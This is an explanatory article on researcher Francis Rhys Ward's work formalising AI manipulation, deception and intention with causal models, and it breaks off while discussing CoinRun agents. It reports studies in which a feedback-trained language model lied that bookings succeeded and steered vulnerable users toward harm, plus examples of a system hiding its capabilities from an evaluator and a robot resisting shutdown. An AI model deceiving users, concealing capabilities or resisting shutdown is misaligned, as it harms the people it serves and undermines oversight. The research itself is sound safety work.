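# Francis Rhys Ward: doctoral research on AI deception, the Causal Incentives Working Group and later work

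## Education, doctorate and the Causal Incentives Working Group

Francis Rhys Ward is a researcher in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. He did his PhD on AI deception at Imperial College London and is now research director of Arrow, a new non-profit in London, according to *Francis Rhys Ward (Rhys)*, his profile at MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers to the field with mentors. His work is most worth reading for its definitions. Words like "deceive", "manipulate" and "intend" are common in arguments about AI, but many machine-learning researchers hesitate to apply them to software because nobody has agreed what they would mean there. Ward's papers try to define them precisely enough to test on a trained system, as *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) does for "intend".

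Ward's student profile at the Safe and Trusted AI CDT lists a BSc in mathematics and its applications from Cardiff and an MSc in artificial intelligence from Imperial, during which he worked on medical AI. His other early work was on game-theoretical software at Cardiff, particle physics at CERN and the University of Warwick, and interpretable AI (models whose workings a person can follow) at the University of York. According to MATS, he began working on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2019.

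In August 2020 he was about to start his doctorate, with a place in the UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI. UKRI is the national research funder. He described his topic as interactions among human and artificial agents, and his tools as game theory, symbolic AI and reward learning, in which a system infers its goal from human feedback. He praised his supervisors without naming them. They were most likely Francesca Toni and Francesco Belardinelli, the two Imperial academics who co-wrote his papers on deception and intention. His public profiles don't list a thesis title or a date for the degree.

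He spent one summer of the PhD at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London organisation that works on reducing suffering in the long-term future, studying what reasons AI agents might have to manipulate humans and each other. In a testimonial for the Center's *Summer Research Fellowship*, he said he mainly valued the freedom to pursue his own interests as part of the doctorate and the company of a bright and varied group of people. He also received two grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on risks to humanity's future. The fund's payout report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists $6,350 in June 2022 and $2,305 in January 2023, both for technical research and community building. It also lists $63,259 for an anonymous student's PhD in Safe and Trusted AI, so Ward's much smaller grants look like top-ups.

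### Early statements of view

*A tale of two research communities*, Ward's 2020 post for the University of York, is about confusion over the term "AI safety", which two groups use differently. Safety engineers set requirements for a system, such as an autonomous vehicle, and then gather evidence, through testing, verification and expert judgement, that the system meets them. The newer group worries about AI more capable than people, and above all about how to give a machine the goals people intend it to have. Ward had worked among the engineers at York and was joining the newer group, and he thought each had something to teach the other.

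He explained the second group with Stuart Russell's example of a coffee robot. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Ward added that this "is the standard way in which we currently build AI". That is an overstatement, because the argument applies to an agent that plans to maximise its expected utility and can foresee its own shutdown, and many working systems do neither. A later paper by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, including Ward, is closer to this view. *Agency from a causal perspective* (2023) notes that content recommenders and satellite navigation show no self-preservation at all, although both are somewhat goal-directed.

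In the York post, Ward also touched on his later doctoral topic, writing that some people argue social media algorithms raise their click rates by changing users' preferences until the users become predictable. By the time he wrote a short statement for the Future of Life Institute's page *Francis Rhys Ward*, his PhD focused on incentives to manipulate humans. When the institute asked why he cared about existential safety, he called himself an effective altruist and a long-termist, someone who gives great weight to how the far future goes, and wrote that AI is "(probably)" the most important influence on it.

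In April 2022 Ward published *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines*, which argues for the claim in its title. He credited the claim to the researcher Paul Christiano and others. Forecasters of AI disagree about when AGI will arrive (timelines) and how abruptly AI will transform the world (take-off). Because "fast" take-off is easy to confuse with "short" timelines, Ward proposed calling take-off "sudden" or "gradual" instead. He used Christiano's definition, under which take-off is gradual if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and sudden otherwise.

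On this reasoning, if AGI is equally hard to build in a gradual world and a sudden one, the gradual world gets there first. Its pre-AGI systems are already useful. They speed up AI research, draw in money and talent, and take over jobs so that more people are free to work on AI. In the sudden world, none of this happens until the last moment. AGI requires a fixed amount of total progress, which accumulates faster in the gradual world.

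The main objection in the comments is that holding the difficulty constant leaves too much unspecified. One commenter worked through two cases. In the first, both worlds would reach AGI in the same year Y before counting the boost from useful early systems, and the boost then puts the gradual world ahead. In the second, both worlds would reach AI of half the difficulty in year Y. The sudden world leaps from there straight to AGI, while the gradual one would need until 1.5Y without the boost. The boost brings that forward only to 1.25Y, so the sudden world still reaches AGI first.

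This objection seems right. The conclusion depends on the area picture's assumption that the sudden curve stays below the gradual one until the threshold. Another commenter noted that early usefulness does not speed anything up if investment is already saturated. Ward changed the post's original title, "Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines", after a reader pointed out that one person could expect a sudden take-off next week and another a gradual one after 2150 without either being inconsistent.

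### The working group

Ryan Carey of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford and Tom Everitt of DeepMind founded the Causal Incentives Working Group in late 2020, according to FHI. Its members use causal models to work out what an AI agent has reason to do, given the structure of its environment. This approach is attractive for safety because researchers can sometimes do this from a diagram, before training the agent.

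*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), the group's central early paper, gives graphical tests for four kinds of incentive. Two of these concern which facts an agent would benefit from knowing and which parts of the world it has reason to influence. The tests are sound, meaning that if a diagram fails the test, no agent in it has the incentive. They are also complete, meaning that some choice of numbers for any diagram that passes will produce the incentive, so a pass shows only that the incentive is possible.

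Everitt is an author of the group's first four papers and of Ward's papers on deception and intention, and the group lists him as the contact for people who want to join. By July 2023 the group had thirteen members, according to the slides for a conference tutorial, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023). Two of them, Ward and his fellow student Matt MacDermott, were at Imperial. MacDermott is the second author of the intention paper and had already worked with Everitt on *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which proposes a causal definition of agency.

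### A causal graph with three variables

All of Ward's formal work uses the same kind of model, which can be illustrated with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The diagram has three variables: the forecast, the decision to take the umbrella, and staying dry. The forecast is a *chance variable*, determined by the world. The umbrella is a *decision variable*, chosen by the agent, who is the walker. Staying dry is a *utility variable*, a number the agent wants to maximise. An arrow means that one variable directly influences another. Arrows run from the forecast and from the umbrella to staying dry. A third arrow, from the forecast to the umbrella, is an information link, which means that the walker sees the forecast before deciding.

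In this invented example, the forecast is rain with probability 0.3, and for now it is always right. Staying dry is worth 1, getting wet is worth 0, and carrying the umbrella subtracts 0.2 whether or not it rains.

A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the agent does for each possible observation. The walker has four. Following the forecast has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.94. Always taking the umbrella gives 0.8, never taking it gives 0.7, and doing the opposite of what the forecast suggests gives 0.56. Without the forecast, the walker could do no better than 0.8, so seeing it raises the best expected utility by 0.14. This increase is the forecast's value of information, one of the four incentive concepts.

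A *setting* is one outcome of all the random factors in the model. This model has two settings, rain and no rain. Once you fix the setting and the policy, every variable has a definite value, so you can ask what would have happened otherwise. For example, the walker took the umbrella on a rainy day and stayed dry. In the same setting without the umbrella, the walker would have gotten wet.

An *intervention* is an outside change to how a variable gets its value. Suppose the council roofs over the whole route, so that the walker stays dry whatever happens. If the walker knows about the roof, the best policy is to leave the umbrella at home, for a utility of 1. If not, the walker keeps following the forecast and still gets 0.94. The group treats these as different interventions, one before the agent chooses a policy and one after. In the first case, the walker stops carrying the umbrella once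 dryness is guaranteed, which suggests that staying dry was the reason for carrying it. Ward's definition of intention starts from this idea.

The three-variable graph has a misleading arrow from the forecast to staying dry, as if the forecast caused the weather. This does no harm as long as the forecast is always right and nobody tampers with it. But if someone prints "no rain" on a rainy day, the walker leaves the umbrella at home and the model wrongly predicts that the walker will stay dry. The solution is to replace the false arrow with a fourth variable, the weather, which has arrows to both the forecast and staying dry. Both graphs can fit the same observations perfectly and differ only in what they predict under interventions, which is why the group insists on causal graphs rather than statistical ones.

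A structural causal influence model consists of the graph, a function for each variable except the decision, and probabilities for the random factors. With several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities, it becomes a structural causal game. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues give a small example in *Causality* (2023). Mr Jones waters his lawn more when he has just sown it. Birds want the seed, which they can't see from a distance, but they can see the sprinkler. Jones therefore has to weigh the benefit to the grass against what the birds can infer from his watering.

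### The 2023 series

That example comes from "Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI", five posts in which the group set out its programme for a general readership in the summer of 2023. Ward co-wrote all but the fourth, on incentives. According to his forum page, *Francis Rhys Ward*, the introduction appeared on 12 June, the primer on causality on 20 June, the post on agency on 30 June and the post on reward hacking, of which he is first author, on 21 July.

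In the introduction, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues argue that most of the concepts needed to discuss safe AI are fundamentally causal. An agent is a system whose goals drive its behaviour, intention concerns the reasons for an action, and deception and manipulation concern how one party influences another's beliefs or actions. If so, a precise account of causes should make these concepts precise too.

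Readers of the causality post objected that somebody has to choose the variables, and an AI system may divide up the world differently. One commenter imagined a sprinkler that should run only when a violet cube lies on the lawn. A cube painted in a fine mix of red and blue looks violet to its owner, but the sensor doesn't register it as violet, so the grass dies. A member of the group conceded that causal claims are relative to a choice of variables, but replied that ordinary language has the same trouble. That is a fair defence of causal models over plain English, but it leaves the choice of variables to the modeller's judgement, and every definition built on the graph depends on that choice.

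Ward's own post applies the graphs to training from human feedback. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, start with a recommender that earns reward when a user clicks "like". What it shows can change the user's preferences, and the preferences affect the reward. The preferences thus lie on a path of arrows from the system's decision to its utility, which is the graphical test for an *instrumental control incentive*: the system may have reason to change the user as a means to reward. (The umbrella walker has no such reason to tamper with the forecast, because no arrow leads to it from the umbrella.)

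They then apply the same test to popular remedies. Giving the human an AI helper that criticises the system's output may make manipulation harder, but the path remains, and the system now has an incentive to fool the helper too. Penalising the system for its impact on the user's preferences may lead it to try to stop the user from developing new interests. A path-specific objective does remove the incentive, by training the system to disregard any reward that reaches it through the user's preferences. Such a system may still change people by accident, so echo chambers remain possible. The analysis is theoretical, and the post leaves open how well path-specific objectives reduce manipulation in practice.

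The post ends by announcing another, on systems that learn the wrong goal from correct rewards, but that post did not appear. A reader who asked about it was told that it had "got stuck on the backburner" and that most of its content would come from a paper by Jon Richens and Everitt. In it, they proved that an agent able to adapt to a wide range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

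## Manipulation and deception: the papers of 2021 to 2023

In reward learning, an assistant that can change what a person does can also change the goal it infers from that person. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) adds a second assistant to this known problem. The three-page abstract appeared at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems.

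They imagine two teams, each with a human and an AI assistant who share a goal that only the human knows at the start. If the second assistant's actions matter to the first team, the first assistant would gain if the second had a different goal. It can't change that goal directly, but the second assistant learns its goal from its own human, so the first can change it by manipulating that human. Ward (2021) had already drawn this in a talk with nearly the same title, as a chain of arrows from the manipulator's decision to the target human's decision, then to the target assistant's decision, and finally to the manipulator's reward.

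The example in the abstract is a game in which teams produce two types of vaccine. Each team's reward is θN₁ + (1 − θ)N₂, where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of each type made and θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the team puts on type one. The humans state which type they prefer, and then the assistants make either 90 of one type or 50 of each. One assistant can also commit to a threat to destroy all the vaccines.

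Suppose the manipulator's team has θ = 0.9 and the target human prefers type two. If the target human says so, the other assistant makes 90 of type two, which are worth 9 to the manipulator's team, whereas 90 of type one would be worth 81. The manipulator therefore gains by making the threat, and the target human's best response is to give in and stop giving honest feedback. In a longer forum post with the same title, Ward (2022) has the manipulator poison the target human instead, which prevents any feedback.

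### The shared value prior and Shah's objection

The proposed remedy is to build in the assumption that all humans want similar things (the Shared Value Prior). In the vaccine game, this means the two weights differ by less than some small ε. According to the abstract, the largest ε that works is 1/18.

That number follows from the payoffs. Fifty of each type is worth exactly 50 to any team, while 90 of the preferred type is worth more than 50 only to a team whose weight on it exceeds 5/9. If the humans name different types, their weights on type one lie on opposite sides of 1/2. If those weights also differ by less than 1/18, neither team's weight on its favourite can exceed 5/9, so extorting 90 of it would leave either team worse off than 50 of each. An assistant can only learn this by hearing the other human's honest answer. Ward and his co-authors make the general point that an agent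 will manipulate someone's action if influencing it is worth more than observing it, and the prior raises the value of observing.

The example works largely because the assumption leaves the teams with almost no conflict of interest. If the true weights were 0.9 and 0.1, an assistant with this prior would wrongly conclude that its own human was nearly indifferent. Ward and colleagues acknowledged that the prior may be false, and that an assistant might use the other human as an "information pump", interrogating them for everything they know.

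The alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked in the comments whether this was "a temporary solution at best". The assistant values the other human's answers only while it is unsure of its own goal. Once it has learned all it can, it no longer needs honest answers and can start manipulating. Shah was already wary of building in an assumption that might be false, and thought doing so for a temporary benefit was particularly bad.

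Ward agreed, and wrote "I'm not sure I endorse the SVP", but thought it was the right type of solution because it changes the training environment to encourage cooperation. He suggested keeping the assistant uncertain for longer, for instance by modelling humans as unsure of their own preferences or as changing them over time. He had found no more robust answer, and expected agents in a world with many powerful actors to have reasons to manipulate each other. Shah's objection still holds, because Ward's suggestion only delays the problem unless the assistant stays uncertain forever.

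Another commenter pointed out that the remedy weakens as the number of people grows, because an assistant may need honest answers from only some of them to learn its goal, leaving it free to manipulate the rest. Ward hadn't considered this, and added that with many potential manipulators, a single one could spoil the evidence for everybody.

A short theorem in the post explains why. Suppose a manipulator can make its target behave in any way, and doesn't care which target ends up with which behaviour. The target's behaviour then no longer varies with its preferences, so an observer learns nothing about them. An observer who can't tell whether manipulation has happened faces the same difficulty, even if it hasn't. Less information about preferences is lost if the manipulator's power is limited, or if the observer knows how the manipulator treats different targets.

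### What counts as manipulation

The 2022 post defines manipulation as influence over someone's action that leaves them with lower utility. This avoids classing all communication as manipulation. But as a commenter on the post observed, almost anything said to a group leaves somebody worse off, so the definition still covers nearly all communication with groups.

A year later, in "Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective", Ward and colleagues defined manipulation differently, as "intentional and covert influence". Manipulation no longer had to be harmful but did have to be intentional, so a recommender trained with a path-specific objective isn't manipulative in this sense even if its users' preferences change.

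"Covert" is the weak part of the definition. A reader objected that any content could appeal to somebody's biases, and one of the authors replied that covert influence is roughly influence that bypasses a person's rational deliberation. This reply depends on a proper definition of bypassing rational deliberation, which the post doesn't give.

The same post considers interpretability as a remedy. If people could see a network's internal workings, they could penalise a plan to manipulate them before it took effect. But the system would then have an incentive to obscure its workings. The authors also warn that an AI brought in to criticise the system might instead help it manipulate the human.

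All of this is theory, but a later experiment shows that training on human feedback can produce manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already had safety training and was almost entirely well behaved at the start, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, where the model's attempt to book a ticket failed, it learned to tell the user that the booking had gone through.

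The most worrying result comes from simulated therapy conversations in which only 2% of users would reward bad advice. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage their harmful habits, while treating everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

The remedies were only partly effective. Adding safety data made little difference, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training mix. When a second model filtered out harmful conversations in the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but began nudging users away from booking at all.

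This is good evidence that feedback can teach a model to manipulate the people who give it, though the users were simulated. It doesn't test Ward's 2022 scenario, because each run has one model and its users, with no second assistant whose goal the model could change.

Williams and colleagues also read the model's written reasoning and found that it quite often justified deceiving users as being for their own good. They noted that this would look like intent in Ward's sense if the written reasoning reflected how the model reached its answers, which it may not.

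### A definition of deception

Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt defined deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. Their definition starts from a philosophical account in which deceiving means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not share. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund restated the definition in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) and tried it out on two small games.

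The definition tests for belief by looking only at behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. An agent S then deceives an agent T about a proposition if three conditions hold:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false.
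3. S does not believe the proposition.

The first condition uses Ward's test for intention: roughly, S intends an outcome if another policy would be just as good for S were that outcome guaranteed anyway. The second excludes cases where nobody is misled. The third excludes honest mistakes, in which S passes on an error that it also acts on.

In the first game, a war game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its own strength and chooses whether to defend or retreat. The target sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 for not being attacked and 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

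Suppose the target attacks if and only if the signaller retreats. A signaller that always defends is never attacked, and its action suits its type nine times in ten, so its expected utility is 2 + 0.9 = 2.9. An honest signaller gets 3 when it is strong and defends, but only 1 when it is weak and retreats, because the target attacks. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so always defending is better for the signaller. The target can do no better than trust the signal, because a signaller that defends is still strong nine times in ten. The two policies are therefore in equilibrium.

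If the target will never attack, whatever it sees, the honest policy earns 3.0, because the signaller can always choose the action that suits it. Always defending still earns 2.9, so the signaller would rather be honest. Its reason for always defending was therefore to prevent an attack, which means that it intends the target's decision and the first condition holds.

The signaller is weak one time in ten, and when it is, it defends and the target holds back. The target would also have held back if it had seen that the signaller was strong, but would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak. By the behavioural test, the target falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

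The third condition requires that the signaller not believe it is strong. It defends whatever its type, so its action wouldn't change if it observed that it was weak, and it fails the second half of the test for belief. All three conditions hold, and the signaller deceives the target. (At this point Sahbane and colleagues print that the signaller does not believe it is "weak", where the condition needs "strong".)

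The verdict is right, but the reasoning behind it is odd. The signaller sees its own type directly, yet by this test it believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak, because its behaviour never depends on its type. The third condition therefore covers agents that ignore the truth as well as agents that know it and hide it. That seems acceptable in a safety test, since the target is misled either way, but this sense of "belief" captures less than the everyday one.

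### Should the definition require intention?

Later researchers disagree about whether deception requires intention. *AI Deception* (2025) leaves intention out and defines deception as a signal that systematically produces false beliefs and so changes the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. This lets researchers look for deception without assuming that a model has mental states. Ward's definition doesn't assume rich mental states either, because it defines belief and intention by how an agent would behave if circumstances changed. But researchers have to work out that behaviour, which is easy in a war game and much harder for a language model.

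*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues for looking beyond effects. A language model may repeat a popular misconception because it was common in its training data, or it may choose a falsehood because the falsehood will mislead. The output could be the same in both cases, but deception explains it only in the second. This seems a good reason to keep intention in the definition, since better data might fix the first model but not the second.

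Smith and Chughtai (2025) also take the intentional view, citing Ward among others. They study systematic attempts to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. Such attempts are hard to detect, and they argue that the workarounds proposed so far are valuable but not enough on their own.

### Two ways to train an honest agent

Sahbane and colleagues used their games to compare two remedies. The first is a path-specific objective, which removes the arrow from the signaller's decision to the target's during training. In the war game, the signaller then learns only from the part of its reward that comes directly from its own action, so it defends when strong and retreats when weak. This honesty lowers its reward in the real game from 2.9 to 2.8. The target's reward rises by the same amount, because it now judges correctly every time instead of nine times in ten.

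The second remedy is shielding, which checks each policy before the agent may adopt it. Training starts from a policy known to be honest. When the algorithm finds a better one, it checks for deception in every setting of the game. If it finds none, the new policy replaces the old one. Otherwise, the agent keeps the old policy. In the war game, shielding produces the same honest policy as the path-specific objective.

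The second game separates the two. The signaller sees a number, 0, 1 or 2, all equally likely, and sends a report to the target, who bets on the number. Usually the signaller gains when the bet is right. One time in ten, it gains more if the target bets on the next number up (counting 0 as the one after 2), so it has a reason to misreport. The target should still follow the reports, because they are right at least nine times in ten and a guess only one time in three.

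Here the signaller can earn reward only by influencing the target. Once the path-specific objective removes that influence, every policy has the same value for the signaller, and it learns nothing. Shielding rejects misleading reports but allows truthful ones, so the signaller learns to report the number honestly.

This is an advantage because a useful assistant has to influence people. The authors point out that a path-specific objective of this kind also stops an agent from teaching, persuading or coordinating with a human. They conclude that shielding "tends to achieve higher reward", but only the second game supports this, since the two methods tie in the first.

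The authors acknowledge several limits. Both games last a single time-step and are simple enough to solve by hand. The target's policy is fixed, so the target never learns to distrust the signaller. The check for deception covers every setting, which might be infeasible in a larger problem, although sampling could help. Shielding also needs a safe policy to start from, and the authors don't know whether it reliably reaches a good policy. For a language model, most of the difficulty would be in finding a safe starting policy and checking the situations the model could face.

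### Language models and mistaken beliefs

Ward also supervised an early attempt to measure deception in language models, a summer project at the research training programme AI Safety Hub Labs. In *Tall Tales at Different Scales*, a post from November 2023, Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues defined deception in terms of properties they could test, and looked at how these changed with model size. The models are now several generations old, so the post is mainly of historical interest.

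*LH-DECEPTION* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on long tasks under a simulated supervisor. Deception varied by model and increased with pressure, and some of it built up in chains that a single-turn test would miss. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) studied training in which a lie detector picks out answers for closer review. With a detector that catches 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% in models with 1 billion parameters to 14% in models with 405 billion. This result is encouraging for this kind of training, but it doesn't show how deceptive large models are without a detector.

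Ward's later theoretical work drops the war game's assumption that both players know what game they are in. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends causal games to agents with different beliefs about the game and about each other's beliefs. It cites the definition of deception as one application of such models but doesn't revise it.

Their example is an AI system that misunderstands its own evaluation. Its capabilities are high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise, and it chooses which level to show. It gets a reward of 1 if a human deploys it and −1 if not. The human can see its real capabilities and is testing its honesty, so the human deploys it only if it shows them truthfully. The system wrongly believes that the human can't see its capabilities and that the human wants to deploy only a weak system. So it always shows low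 capabilities and expects to be deployed every time. When its capabilities are actually high, the human sees the lie and doesn't deploy it. The system earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 on average, whereas honesty would have earned it 1.

Standard game theory handles this case badly. A Nash equilibrium, in which each player's policy is the best reply to the others', exists, but it allows the system to expect random behaviour from a human it believes to be rational. Foxabbott and colleagues instead limit how many layers of belief about belief each agent has, then work out the best replies from the innermost layer outwards. This gives the behaviour just described.

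The system in this example doesn't deceive anyone under the 2023 definition, because the human never holds a false belief. But it tried to, and would have succeeded with a human who couldn't see its capabilities. An evaluator who wants to catch such attempts before they succeed has to test what the system intends.

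## What it means for an AI system to intend an outcome

Ward's definition of deception requires the deceiver to intend the other agent's decision, so it depends on a good test for intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act*, which Ward and colleagues presented at the AAMAS conference in May 2024, develops that test in full.

Machine-learning researchers were reluctant to speak of intention, so Ward and his co-authors wanted a test based on behaviour that would let researchers keep using the everyday word. One group had written of manipulation that "the system acts as if it were pursuing an incentive", but didn't say precisely what that means. Another left intent out of its definition of lying because nobody had clearly defined intention for language models. Murray Shanahan had warned researchers against using words like "believes" and "intends" for AI systems at all. Older formal theories were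 little help, since most of them treat intention as a basic notion and don't combine easily with systems that learn from data.

The paper covers only one sense of "intention", the intention *with which* someone acts, as when Alice waters her plants with the intention of making them grow.

### Three steps to a definition

Under the first version of the definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for it, if that other action were also guaranteed to produce the outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he could have the money without a fire. But he would still want the fire if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

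Lawyers call this direct intent. Indirect intent also covers side effects that are almost certain. Hal Ashton, whose requirements for a definition of algorithmic intent the paper uses, gives the example of someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it. The bomber indirectly intends the deaths but does not intend them under Ward's definition. Similarly, a system that foresees a disaster and carries on does not intend it, so safety evaluators need a separate test for harm.

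The definition covers means to an end. A coffee robot like Russell's intends to get the beans, work the espresso machine and resist being switched off, because it would skip any of these steps if that step were sure to happen without its help.

An agent's intentions also depend on its beliefs. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know they were the same man.

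The second version covers people who act for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and none of these would be enough on its own. To use invented numbers, suppose the donation costs her 3 and each benefit is worth 2. Donating is worth 6 − 3 = 3 to her, and keeping the money is worth 0. If one benefit were sure to come anyway, keeping the money would be worth 2, which is still less than 3. Under the first version, therefore, none of the three benefits counts as a reason for her donation.

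If two of the benefits were guaranteed even if Alice kept the money, keeping it would be worth 4, and she would keep it. The second version therefore lets a group of outcomes count as the reason, as long as no smaller group within it would be enough. Each of the three benefits belongs to such a pair, so Alice intends all three. She also gets the charity's newsletter, which is worth nothing to her. Any group that is enough with the newsletter is also enough without it, so she doesn't intend to receive it.

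Under the third version, an agent may intend an outcome in some settings but not in others. For example, a spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield, which may lie to their east or west. The spy intends them to go whichever way the minefield lies. Sometimes the signal doesn't arrive and the submarines pick a direction at random. If they then enter the minefield, the spy is pleased but didn't intend it, because it would have happened whatever the spy had signalled.

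### The inequality, and a recommender worked through

Let π be the policy the agent follows, π′ an alternative it could have followed, and U its total utility. Let Y be a set of variables and W the settings in which we fix them (each variable can have its own settings). The central condition is:

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed in W to the values it has under π]

The left side is the utility the agent expects from its actual policy, π. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if that policy came with the chosen effects of π. If the alternative is then at least as good, those effects were the agent's reason for preferring π. The agent intends an outcome in a given setting if the outcome's variable is in Y, the setting is one in which we fix that variable, and no smaller choice of variables or settings would satisfy the inequality.

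The paper's running example is a recommender that gets a reward of 1 if a viewer watches what it shows and 0 otherwise. Half of viewers prefer comedy and half prefer drama, and the system knows each viewer's preference. Viewers watch anything that is addictive or in their preferred genre. The system therefore always gets a reward of 1 by showing addictive content or by following the helpful policy of showing each viewer their preferred genre.

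Ward and colleagues conclude that the system showing addictive content intends the viewer to watch, because any other policy would do just as well if the viewer were sure to watch. They don't check each alternative separately. The following calculation applies the paper's definition but is not in the paper.

One alternative to addictive content is a policy of always showing comedy, which earns 0.5. If we fix "watch" for viewers who prefer drama, constant comedy earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and the inequality holds. Fixing "watch" for comedy lovers as well would add nothing, because they watch comedy anyway. The system therefore intends the viewer to watch only when the viewer prefers drama. If the alternative is instead the helpful policy, which earns 1 with nothing fixed, the smallest set that satisfies the inequality is empty and the system intends nothing.

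| Alternative to addictive content | Earns | When the system intends the viewer to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Always comedy | 0.5 | When the viewer prefers drama |
| Always drama | 0.5 | When the viewer prefers comedy |
| Always the genre the viewer doesn't prefer | 0 | In both cases |
| Always the genre the viewer prefers | 1 | Never |

What an agent intends thus depends on which alternatives we compare. This is reasonable, because a reason for doing one thing is usually a reason for doing it *rather than* something else, and this system has no reason to prefer addictive content to helpful content. But the definition leaves the choice of alternatives to the modeller, so someone who compared a harmful system only with equally profitable ones would find that it intended nothing.

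The helpful and addictive recommenders also get the same verdicts when each is compared with the first three policies in the table. Both intend the viewer to watch, and they differ only in how they bring it about. The modeller has to add a variable for whether the viewer is hooked to capture that difference. Then only the addictive system intends to hook drama lovers when the alternative is constant comedy.

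### The main results

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. Roughly, this means the outcome would not have happened in that setting if the agent had decided differently. The proof uses the requirement that the sets be as small as possible. If the alternative policy would have led to the same outcome in some setting, then fixing the outcome there makes no difference, so the smallest set excludes that setting. An agent therefore can't intend an outcome that would be the same under all its policies.

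They also give a test that uses only the diagram. An agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through the outcome, to its utility. Like the group's earlier tests for incentives, the test is sound and complete.

These results all concern the agent's own model, which researchers usually can't inspect in a trained system. The paper therefore adds a behavioural version of the definition, in which we fix the outcome and observe whether the agent changes its policy, instead of checking the inequality. We don't need to know the agent's utility function or beliefs to do this.

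The two versions agree under two assumptions. First, the agent must be *robustly optimal*, meaning that it finds a best policy after every possible intervention. Second, it must keep its original policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative. The second assumption matters in the recommender example because every policy earns 1 once the viewer is sure to watch. Without it, a system that kept showing addictive content out of indifference would seem not to have intended the viewer to watch. No trained system is robustly optimal, so in practice the behavioural test gives evidence of intention but doesn't prove it.

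### What changed from the 2018 definition

The idea of fixing an outcome and asking whether the agent would still act came from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). The paper defined intention relative to an agent's beliefs and utilities, as one ingredient of judgements about moral responsibility. Ward and colleagues kept the first of its two notions of intention and replaced the second.

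The first is the intention to *influence* a variable. An agent has this intention if it would be content with another policy, provided its effect on the variable were sure to happen anyway. This is close to Ward's notion but coarser. For example, a robot surgeon operates on a patient who has a small chance of survival with surgery and none without. The robot intends to influence whether the patient lives, but this notion doesn't distinguish trying to save him from trying to kill him, whereas Ward's definition does. By his definition, if the patient dies, the robot didn't intend the death, because leaving him to die without surgery would not have been just as good for it.

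The second notion, the intention to *bring about* an outcome, was supposed to settle this. It requires that the agent intends to influence the variable, that the outcome is possible, and that no other possible outcome would be better for the agent. The last requirement creates a problem. Suppose that the recommender's viewers sometimes fall asleep with the app running, and that this earns the system more than any other outcome. The 2018 definition then implies that the system intends viewers to "watch" only when they are asleep, although it can't make them fall asleep, and that it doesn't intend them to watch while awake, although that is the purpose of its policy.

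Ward's definition reverses both verdicts, which is a clear improvement. A sleeping viewer "watches" under every policy, so this setting no longer counts, and an outcome no longer has to be the best possible to be intended. The definition also keeps what was right in the older account, because an agent that intends to influence a variable always intends at least one of that variable's outcomes in Ward's sense.

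### Game agents and GPT-4

The first demonstration reinterprets other researchers' experiments on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In the standard game, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on this version, the agent ignored it and ran on to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A second agent, trained with coins in many different places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it. By the behavioural test, only the second agent intended to get the coin.

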